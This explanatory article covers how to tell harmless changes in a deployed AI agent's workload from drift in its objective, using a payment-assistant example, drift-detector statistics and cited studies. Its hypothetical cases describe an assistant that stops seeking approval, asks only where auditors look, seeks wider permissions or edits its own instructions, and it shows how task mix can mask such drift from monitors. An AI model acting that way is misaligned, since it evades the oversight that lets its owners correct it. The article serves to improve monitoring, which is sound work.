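# Telling benign distribution shift from value drift in deployed AI agents

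## What a monitor sees and what it has to infer

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions, such as running code, calling outside software or sending messages to other agents. Companies use agents to write software, serve customers and keep records, and an agent's behaviour rarely stays constant after release. Often the cause is benign distribution shift, a change in the agent's circumstances that alters its overall behaviour while its objective stays the same and acceptable. For example, the agent may receive different work and handle it as it always would have. Sometimes the cause may be value drift, a change over time in the objective the agent pursues, which can lead it to pursue something its owners do not want. Both can change the figures a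 company tracks in exactly the same way.

### An assistant, its log and its monitor

Suppose a company has built an assistant on a large language model. Employees send it requests, and it reads mail and files, updates customer records, issues refunds and pays suppliers. A single request may take many steps, in which the assistant splits the job into parts, calls a tool, reads the result, revises its plan and carries on. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, include this loop in their definition of an agentic system and add that humans check on such a system far less often than it acts. The assistant asks an employee for approval before some actions but not others, and the company monitors how often it asks.

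*Claude Code*, the AI Agent Index's entry on Anthropic's coding agent, lists user permission as a requirement for running commands, editing files and reading files outside the starting directory. These rules are in the software around the model. The model also stops on its own, and in Anthropic's sample, 11% of these stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so the rate of asking depends heavily on the work, even when the agent hasn't changed.

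The log records what the agent did and under what circumstances, but a full log is hard to get. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, describe a bank that would have to keep every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange with other agents. They argue that this becomes impractically costly, and that several parties hold the data and do not share it. Anthropic faced the same limit as a model provider. It could not reliably join its customers' separate requests into sessions, or tell whether the financial trades its model ordered went through.

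A monitor is the software, people or both that read the log and raise an alert when something looks wrong. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, uses the word more broadly, for any measurement of a system after it goes into at least partial operation. In either sense, a monitor has a record of the agent's actions and some of the circumstances, but no record of its objective.

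### Context, policy and overall behaviour

The context, c, is everything the agent receives before it acts and may properly take into account: the task, the user, the instructions, the tools and the state of the environment. For the assistant, one context might be a junior employee's request to refund a known customer, with the current spending rules in force. The policy, π(a|c), is the agent's probability of taking each action a, such as "ask for approval", in context c.

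An agent's policy has to consist of probabilities because, as Rao and colleagues note, an agent may produce different results when a user gives it the same instruction twice. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a policy by running a language model ten times on each of many small mazes and taking the relative frequency of its moves. They could not use the model's own probabilities, because by the time it has finished reasoning it gives its chosen move a probability close to 1. Measuring a policy is harder for a company, because exactly the same context rarely recurs. The monitor must therefore group similar contexts, and somebody has to decide what counts as similar.

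The objective (or "values", used here in the same sense) is what the agent's choices are directed at across contexts. The company wants the assistant to get employees' work done within the authority it has given the assistant. This lasting role differs from the request of the moment. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) applies the distinction in a detector that compares actions against a persistent profile of the agent's purpose. The detector can flag an action that serves the user's request but exceeds what the organisation deployed the agent to do, which may include a payment that an employee asked for.

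Overall behaviour follows from contexts and policy by an identity:

p(a) = Σ_c p(c) π(a|c)

Here p(c) is how often each context occurs and p(a) is how often the agent takes the action overall. For example, the assistant's overall rate of asking for approval is the average of its rates on each kind of task, weighted by each kind's share of the tasks. If p(a) has changed, then p(c), the policy π, or both have changed. A change in p(c) while π stays the same is called covariate shift, and a change in how the agent acts in the same context is called policy change.

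With 0 for an earlier period and 1 for the current one, the movement splits exactly in two:

p₁(a) − p₀(a) = Σ_c [p₁(c) − p₀(c)] π₀(a|c) + Σ_c p₁(c) [π₁(a|c) − π₀(a|c)]

The first sum is the effect the new contexts would have had under the old policy. The second is the effect of the new policy in the contexts the agent now meets. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) sets up the same split for any inputs and outcome, and points out that it requires the average outcome under new inputs and old behaviour, which nobody has observed. The company's log covers the earlier assistant on earlier tasks and the current assistant on current tasks, but not the earlier assistant on current tasks.

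The two sums can also have opposite signs. If riskier requests arrive while the assistant grows less inclined to ask on each kind of request, the approval rate may hardly move at all. A steady figure is therefore weak evidence of a steady agent. (A worked case with numbers follows in the discussion of drift detectors.)

Anthropic's data on Claude Code illustrate how hard it is to separate the causes of a change in agent behavior. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the whole explanation. Users may also have been setting more ambitious tasks, the user base was growing, and the product was improving daily. Anthropic wrote that it could not measure these changes in isolation, although it owns the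 product and can follow whole sessions. When the figure later fell somewhat, Anthropic again had only hypotheses, including a doubling of the user base and a return from holiday projects to office work.

The monitor compares an agent's current behaviour with its behaviour during a reference period, a stretch of past behaviour that has been accepted. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends repeated runs to establish how much an agent normally varies, with separate baselines for each class of scenario and for the agent's accumulated state. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that when a model provider releases a new version, the deploying firm detects no change, and the monitor keeps using a baseline from the old model. It proposes suspending the agent, discarding the baseline and building another through a fresh validation run.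 This is sensible, but if the new model has a different objective and the validation run misses it, the monitor will treat the resulting behaviour as normal.

### Where agents depart from ordinary model monitoring

Most methods for detecting drift come from work on predictive models, which take an input and guess a label. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from patients' records. The model stays the same in each of the following cases, while the patients or the disease change. If somewhat younger patients start to arrive, the inputs have changed, but the training data covers such patients well and no alarm is necessary. If the new patients are much older than any in the training data, the predictions may fail. If a new microbe makes sepsis especially severe in children, the relation between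 input and label has changed, which statisticians call concept shift.

For an agent, the action takes the place of the label, and policy change is the counterpart of concept shift. The agent's action is logged as soon as it happens, whereas true labels, as Rao and colleagues report from the literature, often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. But the hospital can tell from a label whether the prediction was right, while nobody can tell from the logged payment alone whether the assistant should have asked first. The classic detectors also help little in finding the cause of drift. *TRACE* (2026) describes them as tracking one model's error rate against true labels, and notes that they detect drift without locating its origin.

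The identity's division is also less clean for agents, because an agent's actions help to produce its next contexts. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) attributes a change in data to the separate mechanisms that generate them, on the ground that such mechanisms often change independently. A change to a hospital's model, for example, does not change the ages of its patients. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), by contrast, describes shifts that cascade around the loop between agent and environment, from a misread request to a wrong tool call to a misleading result. If the assistant stops asking and pays the wrong suppliers, complaints and corrections will follow, and the monitor will record a new mix of tasks, which is a change in p(c) caused by a change in π.

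### Seven causes of a change in behaviour

| Cause | Example in the assistant | What moves | The objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mix of familiar tasks | More small refunds, fewer contract changes | p(c) | Same; benign if it was acceptable before |
| Unfamiliar tasks | First requests from a newly bought subsidiary | p(c), with no past policy to compare | Unknown from the log alone |
| Changed instructions, tools or surrounding software | A higher spending limit; a payment tool that can reverse transfers | p(c) if the log includes the change; otherwise it looks like π | Usually the same; benign if the company intended the effect |
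| Changed ability or beliefs | The assistant wrongly takes a manager's note for an approval | π | Same, but the result may be harmful |
| Accumulated history | Months of saved notes in which staff approved everything | p(c) or π, depending on what counts as context | May be the same or changed |
| Changed objective | Finishing quickly now outweighs staying within its authority | π | Changed: value drift |
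| Old unwanted goal that new conditions reveal | It only ever asked where auditors would look; a new tool leaves no audit trail | p(c); π may be as it always was | Same, and never acceptable |

Changes in circumstances are common and can be large. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists shifting prompts, new user populations, evolving document collections, model updates and adversarial use. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, found that even moderate shifts in what users ask were associated with an average performance loss of 73%. Covariate shift can therefore be harmful, because an assistant with the right objective can still do badly at work it does not understand.

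The third row of the table matters because it often goes unnoticed. In Claude Code, newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. A monitor that counted approvals but ignored this setting would make it look as if the agent were avoiding supervision, when the users had turned off manual approval. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) adds that a model's behaviour may change while its public name stays the same. Whether such a change belongs to p(c) or to π depends partly on what the company logs.

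An agent's history complicates monitoring because only some of it should affect what the agent does. An approval earlier in the same task, for example, is legitimate context. But experiments on goal drift, in which agents depart from an assigned objective during long runs, suggest that history that should make no difference sometimes changes their behavior.

The case in the last row is neither benign shift nor value drift. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a game-playing agent could still solve levels under new conditions but no longer pursued the coins. The agent's goal need not have changed. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) points out that several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour in a given setting. Syed and colleagues therefore list goal misgeneralization separately from value drift. If an agent's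 objective changed last month, its earlier record was sound and the company may be able to restore an earlier version safely, but if the goal was always wrong, the earlier version has the same problem.

A change in an agent's abilities or beliefs is also neither benign shift nor value drift, because the agent's objective is intact but its policy is not. Fixing it requires repairing the model or its information. Asking whether an alert reflects benign shift or value drift is a reasonable first step, but a monitor that can give only those two answers will misclassify several of the causes above.

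### How literally to take "objective"

People have to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour, sometimes with help from the model's internal activity, because logs don't show it directly. Arghal and colleagues state that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents. One reason is that an agent's actions depend on both its goals and its beliefs. With animals, observers can assume hunger or fear and work out what the animal believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that with language models both goals and beliefs are often uncertain, so the evidence falls far short of settling which ones to attribute. For example, an assistant that stops asking about refunds may care less about authority, or may believe that refunds no longer need approval.

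Researchers also disagree about whether a system's goals are a matter of fact. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of explaining a system by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. If doing so is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining what the system does, the paper takes that as good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They start from a definition on which a mouse has the goal of eating cheese to the extent that this hypothesis predicts its moves. If there is no cheese, aimless wandering fits the hypothesis as well as any other behavior. Even with cheese in the maze, it is unclear whether the mouse's goal is to eat this piece, to eat any piece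 or to stop being hungry. They conclude that the measure captures the fit between a formal model and the system. The same problem arises for the assistant, because "stay within authority" and "stay within authority where auditors look" predict the same behavior as long as the auditors look everywhere.

The experimental evidence on language models is mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings of outcomes to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted about 94% of held-out choices, but it also reports a gap between such rankings and behaviour. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) had models choose between fixed alternatives and seven versions of each of 100 statements, ranging from least to most desirable. A model with coherent values should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 met that standard in 41.3%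 of cases without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The test is strict, since a single small dip counts as failure, but these results don't fit a model with one consistent set of values.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices inside different jobs, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad ordering of outcomes across categories held up, but the rates at which models traded one outcome against another changed by a median factor of 2.47. A company that measured its assistant's values during one kind of work and again during another could therefore find drift even though the model hadn't changed. There is also some doubt about whose values these are. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that users deal with an "Assistant" character that the underlying model has learned to simulate.

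A monitor can do its job without settling the philosophical question of what an objective is. On the modest reading, an objective is a hypothesis that predicts an agent's choices across many contexts, including ones it has not yet met. Value drift then means that the old hypothesis no longer predicts those choices and another now predicts them better. Detecting drift still requires comparing the agent's behavior under the same circumstances before and after. The company mainly needs to know how the assistant will act on the next payment that nobody checks, and this reading is enough for that.

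## Why simple drift detectors flag harmless changes of work

Most drift detectors compare an agent's overall behaviour in two periods. They can raise an alert when employees merely give the agent different work, and they can miss a real change in how it acts.

### How the usual detector works

*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) describes a structure that existing detectors share. The detector takes one sample from the reference period and one from recent data, measures the distance between them, and raises an alert if the distance passes a threshold. Its designer sets the threshold so that the false positive rate stays at a low level, such as 5%, when both samples come from the same distribution.

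For the assistant, the simplest version compares how often it asked for approval. If it asked on a share p̂₀ of n₀ tasks in the reference period and on a share p̂₁ of n₁ recent tasks, the distance in standard errors is

z = (p̂₁ − p̂₀) / √[p̂₀(1 − p̂₀)/n₀ + p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/n₁]

When the underlying rate has not changed, z falls outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time, so a company might set an alert for values outside that range.

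Other detectors compare whole distributions. A popular measure of the distance between two samples, the maximum mean discrepancy, requires only a function that scores how similar two records are. Its square is the average similarity within the reference sample, plus the average similarity within the recent sample, minus twice the average similarity between the two. To estimate how large a distance could arise by chance, the detector shuffles the labels "reference" and "recent" many times and recomputes the distance after each shuffle.

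In practice, companies watch cruder measures. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of failures in AI systems, lists output length, similarity to baseline outputs, proxies for quality, and user satisfaction as indicators of "model drift". That single class includes both a provider's silent update and a change in the inputs. For the assistant, the update would change π and the new inputs would change p(c), but either could change the same measures.

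A detector that watches only the assistant's actions tests whether p₁(a) = p₀(a), but the company wants to know whether π₁(a|c) = π₀(a|c). Because p(a) also depends on the mix of contexts, it can change even when π(a|c) does not.

### A false alarm and a missed change

Suppose the company sorts the assistant's tasks into routine and sensitive ones and examines 1,000 tasks per period. In the reference period, 80% of the tasks are routine. In both later cases, 50% are routine, perhaps because the finance department has started to use the assistant.

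| Period | Asked on routine tasks | Asked on sensitive tasks | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80 of 800 (10%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 20% |
| Case A | 50 of 500 (10%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 35% |
| Case B | 25 of 500 (5%) | 175 of 500 (35%) | 20% |

In case A, the assistant treats each kind of task exactly as before, but the overall rate rises by 15 points. The z-score is about 7.6, far beyond what chance would produce. The detector has correctly found that p(a) changed, but the alert is a false alarm if it is taken as evidence of value drift.

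In case B the overall rate is the same as in the reference period, so z is 0 and the company gets no alert. But the assistant now asks on only 35% of sensitive tasks, a fall of 25 points. In a test on the sensitive tasks alone, that fall would be about 6 standard errors. The assistant carried out 325 sensitive tasks without asking, compared with the 200 expected at its old rate. It may have a new objective or only a new belief about which tasks need approval, but the company would want to know in either case.

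In the split of p₁(a) − p₀(a) introduced earlier, the new mix contributes +15 points in both cases. The policy contributes nothing in case A and −15 points in case B, where the two effects cancel.

Statisticians call the problem in case A confounding. The company wants to compare the old assistant with the current one, but the two did different kinds of work, and the kind of work affects how often the assistant asks. Similarly, if doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the treated patients may do worse than the others even if the drug is harmless. Cobb and Van Looveren formalize this parallel by treating "recent" as a treatment and asking whether it has an effect when the context is held fixed.

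Case B is an example of masking, in which a change in the mix hides a change in the policy. The overall rate can even move in the wrong direction. If 70% of the tasks in case B were sensitive, the assistant would ask on 26% of all tasks, and a z of about 3.2 would suggest that it had become more cautious. It would in fact be asking less often on both kinds of task. (This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox.)

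A more elaborate distance does not solve the problem. In case B the distribution of the assistant's actions, asking or not asking, is identical in the two periods, so any measure of the distance between those distributions is zero. The company could feed the detector the tasks as well, but then it would raise an alert in both cases:

| What the detector compares | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate of asking | Alert | No alert |
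| Mix of tasks | Alert | Alert |
| Tasks and actions together | Alert | Alert |
| Rate of asking within each kind of task | No alert | Alert |

Only the comparison within each kind of task distinguishes a change of work from value drift, and it works only if the company has sorted the tasks well. If "sensitive" covers both small refunds and contract changes, the mix of the two can shift within that category too.

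Some detectors rely mainly on the user's requests. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), which aims to detect "persona drift" in production agents, scores the user's prompt by its similarity to examples of expected work and of deviations. Its thresholds come from a test on 100 synthetic prompts. Because the score depends on the prompt, an unfamiliar request can trigger an alert regardless of what the agent does. Users can mark an alert as a false positive, which adds the prompt to the examples of expected work. This should reduce repeat alerts about the same work, but it doesn't test whether the agent still handles that work as it should.

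Cobb and Van Looveren give the example of a camera that records animals around the clock. At night it photographs only wolves and owls, and its owner doesn't want an alert every evening. But an owl in a daytime batch would be a sign that something had changed. In their simulations, even slightly narrowing the range of contexts made the false-positive rates of conventional tests badly wrong.

Measures of oversight for deployed agents also depend on how hard the work is. Claude Code asks for clarification more often on complex tasks, as described above. On Anthropic's public API, however, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and only 67% on highly complex ones. If a company's work became harder, one of its oversight figures could rise and another fall without any change in the agent.

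Anthropic's data may also show masking. The median length of a Claude Code turn, the time from when the agent starts working until it stops, stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months of rapid growth. Anthropic considers this unsurprising because new users are less experienced and less likely to give the agent full latitude. Their arrival may have offset longer turns among established users.

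### Expressed values depend on the task

Confounding also affects attempts to measure an AI system's values directly. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values that Anthropic's Claude models expressed in real conversations. They randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the model had to make subjective judgments. A Claude model then labelled the values in the responses, where a value was any normative consideration that appeared to guide a response, such as "transparency" or "patient wellbeing". The procedure found 3,307 values.

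The researchers then compared how often each value appeared in each kind of task (O) with how often it would appear if values and tasks were unrelated (E). With pᵢ and pⱼ for the overall shares of the value and the task, they computed a chi-square residual:

r = (O − E) / √[E(1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)]

If a value and a task are unrelated, the residual r follows a standard normal distribution. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Huang and colleagues treated residuals above 4.33 as significant. "Historical accuracy" reached 24.55 in discussions of controversial historical events, and "creative collaboration" reached 20.73 in science fiction writing. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, as was "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics. For an association of a given strength, the residual grows with the square root of the sample size, so these figures are better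 evidence that the associations exist than of how strong they are.

The values Claude expressed also depended on the values the user expressed. Claude tended to express "authenticity" when users did, and "ethical integrity" and "honesty" when users expressed "deception". When users expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one in 20.1% of the conversations where it supported them and 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted.

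Drift probably doesn't explain these differences, because all the conversations took place within about a week and 91% were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If many more people had asked for relationship advice a month later, "healthy boundaries" would probably have become more common even if the model had stayed the same. A monitor that tracked the overall frequency of each value would have reported that increase as a change in Claude's values.

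Human reviewers checked 80 conversations and agreed with the labels for Claude's values in 98.8% of cases (±3.3 points) and with those for users' values in 93.8%. However, the reviewers judged labels the model had already produced, and the researchers did not test whether reviewers agreed with one another. They also warn that a Claude model may be predisposed to find values its own training emphasises, such as helpfulness. The data cover a single week of traffic, so they can't be used to measure change over time.

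If a user asks for a prayer, the labelling model may record "religious devotion" among Claude's values, even though Claude was only writing what the user wanted. An increase in requests for prayers would then make Claude appear more devout, even if its values had not changed.

A newer study, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026), controls for the task, the topic and the user's own values before comparing models, in order to remove such effects. It covers 309,815 conversations, divided equally among three models and 20 languages, and reduces the many values to four axes, such as warmth against rigor. The differences between models were detectable but small compared with the variation between conversations. The largest reported departure from the average was Opus 4.7's lean toward caution, at 0.24 standard deviations. Replacing one of these models with another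 would be a real change to a company's assistant, but a modest change in who used it, or for what, might hide the effect.

Language is also part of the context. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian, so a growing share of Hindi speakers would make the average response warmer. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* notes, however, that the four axes capture only about 15% of the variation that remains after the controls, and that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned the labels.

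### The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

The choice of contexts matters even when both versions of a model get the same questions. In 2023 many users believed that OpenAI's GPT-4 was getting worse, and *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm it. The researchers asked the March and June versions whether given numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The older GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8% (Fortune, 2023).

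Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks and one that always answered "composite" would get none, although neither could tell the difference. They added 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. For GPT-3.5 the pattern was reversed. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task, and that OpenAI's updates had changed the models' behaviour without any sign of lost ability.

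Chen and colleagues then revised their paper, adding 500 composite numbers to the test. On the revised test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. They confirmed that the June version of GPT-4 called nearly every number composite. Answering this way scores about 50% on a balanced test and almost nothing on a test of primes, so changing the mix of questions shrank the measured fall from 95 points to 33.

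The two sides still disagreed about the March version. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and more than half of the composites in that range are even. The March version could recognise many of these easy cases, which Narayanan and Kapoor had deliberately excluded. Both sides also examined the same answer about 19,997, in which GPT-4 listed the possible divisors and said that none worked. Chen and colleagues considered this correct reasoning, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought the model had only pretended to check, because it showed no divisions.

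GPT-4's policy did change. The June version had largely stopped reasoning step by step when asked to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without the instruction to reason step by step, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%, so the size of the apparent decline also depended on the wording of the prompt. A test that used only primes could show that GPT-4 had changed, but not whether it had lost an ability or started guessing differently. Testing the company's assistant only on payments that need approval would have the same defect, because an assistant that asked about everything would get a perfect score.

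### Why a less sensitive detector does not help

When harmless changes cause too many alerts, people often make the detector less sensitive. Cobb and Van Looveren object that this also makes it worse at finding the changes that matter.

Suppose the company raises the threshold from 1.96 to 8 standard errors. Case A, at 7.6, no longer causes an alert. But if the mix returns to 80% routine tasks and the assistant stops asking for approval on sensitive tasks altogether, the overall rate falls from 20% to 8%, and z is about −7.9, so the company gets no alert. False alarms also remain possible, since a rise in the share of sensitive tasks to 60% would give a z of 10 even if the assistant's policy had not changed.

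No threshold helps with case B, because the overall rate has not moved. If the company lowered the threshold to 1, it would get an alert about a third of the time, just as often as if nothing had changed. More data makes false alarms more likely. With 1,000 tasks per period, the share of sensitive tasks must rise from 20% to about 27% before the expected z passes 1.96, but with 10,000 tasks a rise to just over 22% is enough.

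Even when the work stays the same, fewer false alarms mean more missed changes. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, derives the smallest fall in a success rate that a simple threshold can reliably detect:

δ ≥ (z₁₋α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / √n

Here α is the accepted probability of a false alarm, β is the desired probability of detection, z₁₋α and z_β are the corresponding standard normal quantiles, σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single outcome before and after the change, and n is the number of outcomes. A smaller α increases z₁₋α and therefore the smallest detectable fall. For a success rate of 80%, 20 outcomes, α = 5% and β = 80%, that fall is about 24 points. If the monitor checks 67 times and divides the 5% among those checks, it is 38 points. With a single check, combining six conversations lowers it from 24 points to 10, but the formula holds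 only if nothing except the success rate has changed.

Şenol also tried several detectors on 100-turn conversations with older models. For each model, question difficulty changed on a schedule in 18 conversations and did not change in 12. A detector that tracked accuracy caught 6 of the 18 changes with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A rule that tracked the coherence of the models' reasoning raised an alert in 11 of the 18 changed conversations with Llama and 16 of 18 with Gemma, but also in 6 and 3 of the 12 unchanged ones, respectively. Because the scheduled changes were in the questions, even perfect detection would have shown only that a detector could recognise different work.

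Some measures do not detect a serious change at any threshold. When GPT-4o-mini had to rely on the full history of a conversation, its accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty. Over the same turns, the text similarity of its repeated replies to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A company monitoring for more erratic wording would have seen a slight improvement. Agreement between the final answers did fall, from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly and long after most of the accuracy was gone.

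## Choosing which circumstances to hold constant

Comparing an agent's behaviour within each kind of task can separate a change in its work from a change in the agent, but someone must first decide which tasks count as the same kind. Most of the judgement in drift detection goes into that decision. If the comparison doesn't hold constant a circumstance that affects how the agent acts, a harmless change in that circumstance will cause false alarms. But holding constant something the agent itself brought about may hide real drift.

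### What comes before the action, and what the agent produced

A change of work affects an assistant's behaviour along a path from time to context to action. For example, after the company buys a subsidiary, the new employees send unfamiliar requests, and the assistant asks for approval more often. If the assistant's objective changes over the same months, the new requests confound the comparison. Drift can also take a longer path, from objective to earlier actions to later context to action. An assistant that cares less about its limits may write itself looser notes, which then become part of the context for its later actions.

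*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) explains which variables an analyst should hold constant when estimating the effect of a treatment on an outcome. In detecting drift, the treatment is a change in the assistant's objective and the outcome is its action. The analyst should hold the task constant, because this blocks the path by which time affects both the objective and the action, but should not hold constant the notes that a drifting assistant wrote, because they carry part of the effect being estimated.

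The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) advises adjusting for variables that precede the treatment and cause the treatment or the outcome, and generally not adjusting for variables that come after the treatment. For an agent, this means holding constant the circumstances that precede and affect its action, and being wary of holding constant anything its own behaviour produced.

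The rule has exceptions. Cinelli and colleagues show that holding even an earlier variable constant can introduce bias if two hidden causes both affect it, one of which also affects the treatment and the other the outcome. Holding some later variables constant does no harm. Holding constant a consequence of the action, such as a supplier's complaint about a payment, generally distorts the size of a change in behaviour but does not make a change appear where there was none.

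Cobb and Van Looveren state formally what a good choice of context must achieve. Let Z be 0 for tasks from the reference period and 1 for recent ones, and let A⁰ and A¹ be the actions that the old and the current assistant would take on a task. The context C is sufficient if

Z ⫫ (A⁰, A¹) | C

The assumption is that old and recent tasks with the same context do not differ in any way that affects what either assistant would do. The log cannot confirm this, because it records only one assistant's action for each task. The company has to rely on what it knows about the work.

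### An agent that seeks wider permissions

Suppose the assistant begins to request wider permissions early in its jobs, and employees usually click "yes". With wide permissions, it rarely needs approval for individual actions. The table shows how often it asked for approval, grouped by the permissions it held at the time.

| Permissions when it acted | Reference period | Current period |
|---|---|---|
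| Standard | 270 of 900 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Wide | 5 of 100 (5%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| All tasks | 275 of 1,000 (27.5%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |

A monitor that holds permissions constant detects no change. It would classify the fall from 27.5% to 15% as a harmless shift towards contexts where asking is rare, even though the assistant caused that shift.

The company can't ignore permissions, since an administrator who raised them would produce the same table. Medicine has the same difficulty. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* describes how, before 2016, doctors started HIV patients on antiretroviral drugs only when their count of certain immune cells fell below a threshold. The drugs then raised the count, so it was both a reason for treatment and a result of it.

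For the assistant, the company can hold constant the permissions each job started with and treat any request for more as an action to monitor. If 900 jobs in each period started with standard permissions, the approval rate on those jobs fell from 30% to 16% (145 of 900), which makes the drift visible again.

Holding the later permissions constant can also create differences that aren't real. In the reference period, jobs with wide permissions were mostly ones that needed them. In the current period, many are ordinary jobs, so the comparison is between demanding work and easy work. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) notes that adjusting for a mediator may remove part of an effect and may also introduce new bias. Police data have a similar flaw. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) explains that official records contain only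 the encounters in which an officer made a stop. An analyst who uses those records to compare rates of violence across drivers' races has already conditioned on the officers' decisions about whom to stop.

### Ten candidates

| Circumstance | Risk if the monitor leaves it out | Risk if the monitor holds it constant |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | New work looks like drift | Hides drift if the assistant chooses or redefines its tasks |
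| User group | More expert staff change the figures | Hides drift if the assistant's conduct drives some users away |
| Instructions | A new refund rule looks like a new objective | Hides drift if the assistant edits its own instructions |
| Permissions | A higher spending limit looks like less care | Hides an assistant that seeks wider permissions |
| Tool versions | A changed payment tool looks like changed conduct | Hides drift if the assistant installs its own tools |
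| Time | The month-end rush looks like drift | Leaves nothing to compare if "time" means the exact date |
| Conversation history | Longer conversations look like drift | Hides drift that earlier replies carry forward |
| Memory | Notes on a new customer look like drift | Hides gradual change that the notes have absorbed |
| Files the agent wrote | Work on a different draft looks like drift | Hides a new aim in the assistant's own plans |
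| Other agents' messages | Another agent's fault looks like this one's | Hides drift if this agent prompted the messages |

Task mix can shift substantially. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share spent on fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. User expertise also matters. A novice's prompt set off about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words. This gap appeared within every kind of work, so if a monitor held only the task constant, an influx of experts could look like an agent acting more on its own.

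A behavior that appears mostly under certain instructions may still come from training. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more after the launch of GPT-5.1. A later analysis found that the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, which made goblins about 78 times as frequent under that setting as elsewhere. Its instructions called for playful language, so a monitor might have attributed the habit to context. But OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded creature metaphors while training models for that personality, and during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them.

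When OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4's responses fell because that context had disappeared. GPT-5.5 never had the personality setting but mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. A verbal tic is hardly a new objective, but the case shows why the monitor should compare versions within each setting, even when one setting accounts for most of the behaviour.

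With tool versions, the difficulty is telling which changes matter. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, studied "skills", written procedures that agents reuse. Changing a version number in a comment doesn't affect a skill, but changing the version of a required software package may break it. Checks on every changed value produced 40% false positives. The researchers' system first identifies which values the procedure relies on, and it raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed. With the best model, it caught 76% of known relevant changes, so its selectivity also led it to miss some.

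Time of day and day of the week are reasonable context for the assistant, but the calendar date is not. No date falls in both the reference period and the current period, so including the date would leave the two periods with no overlap.

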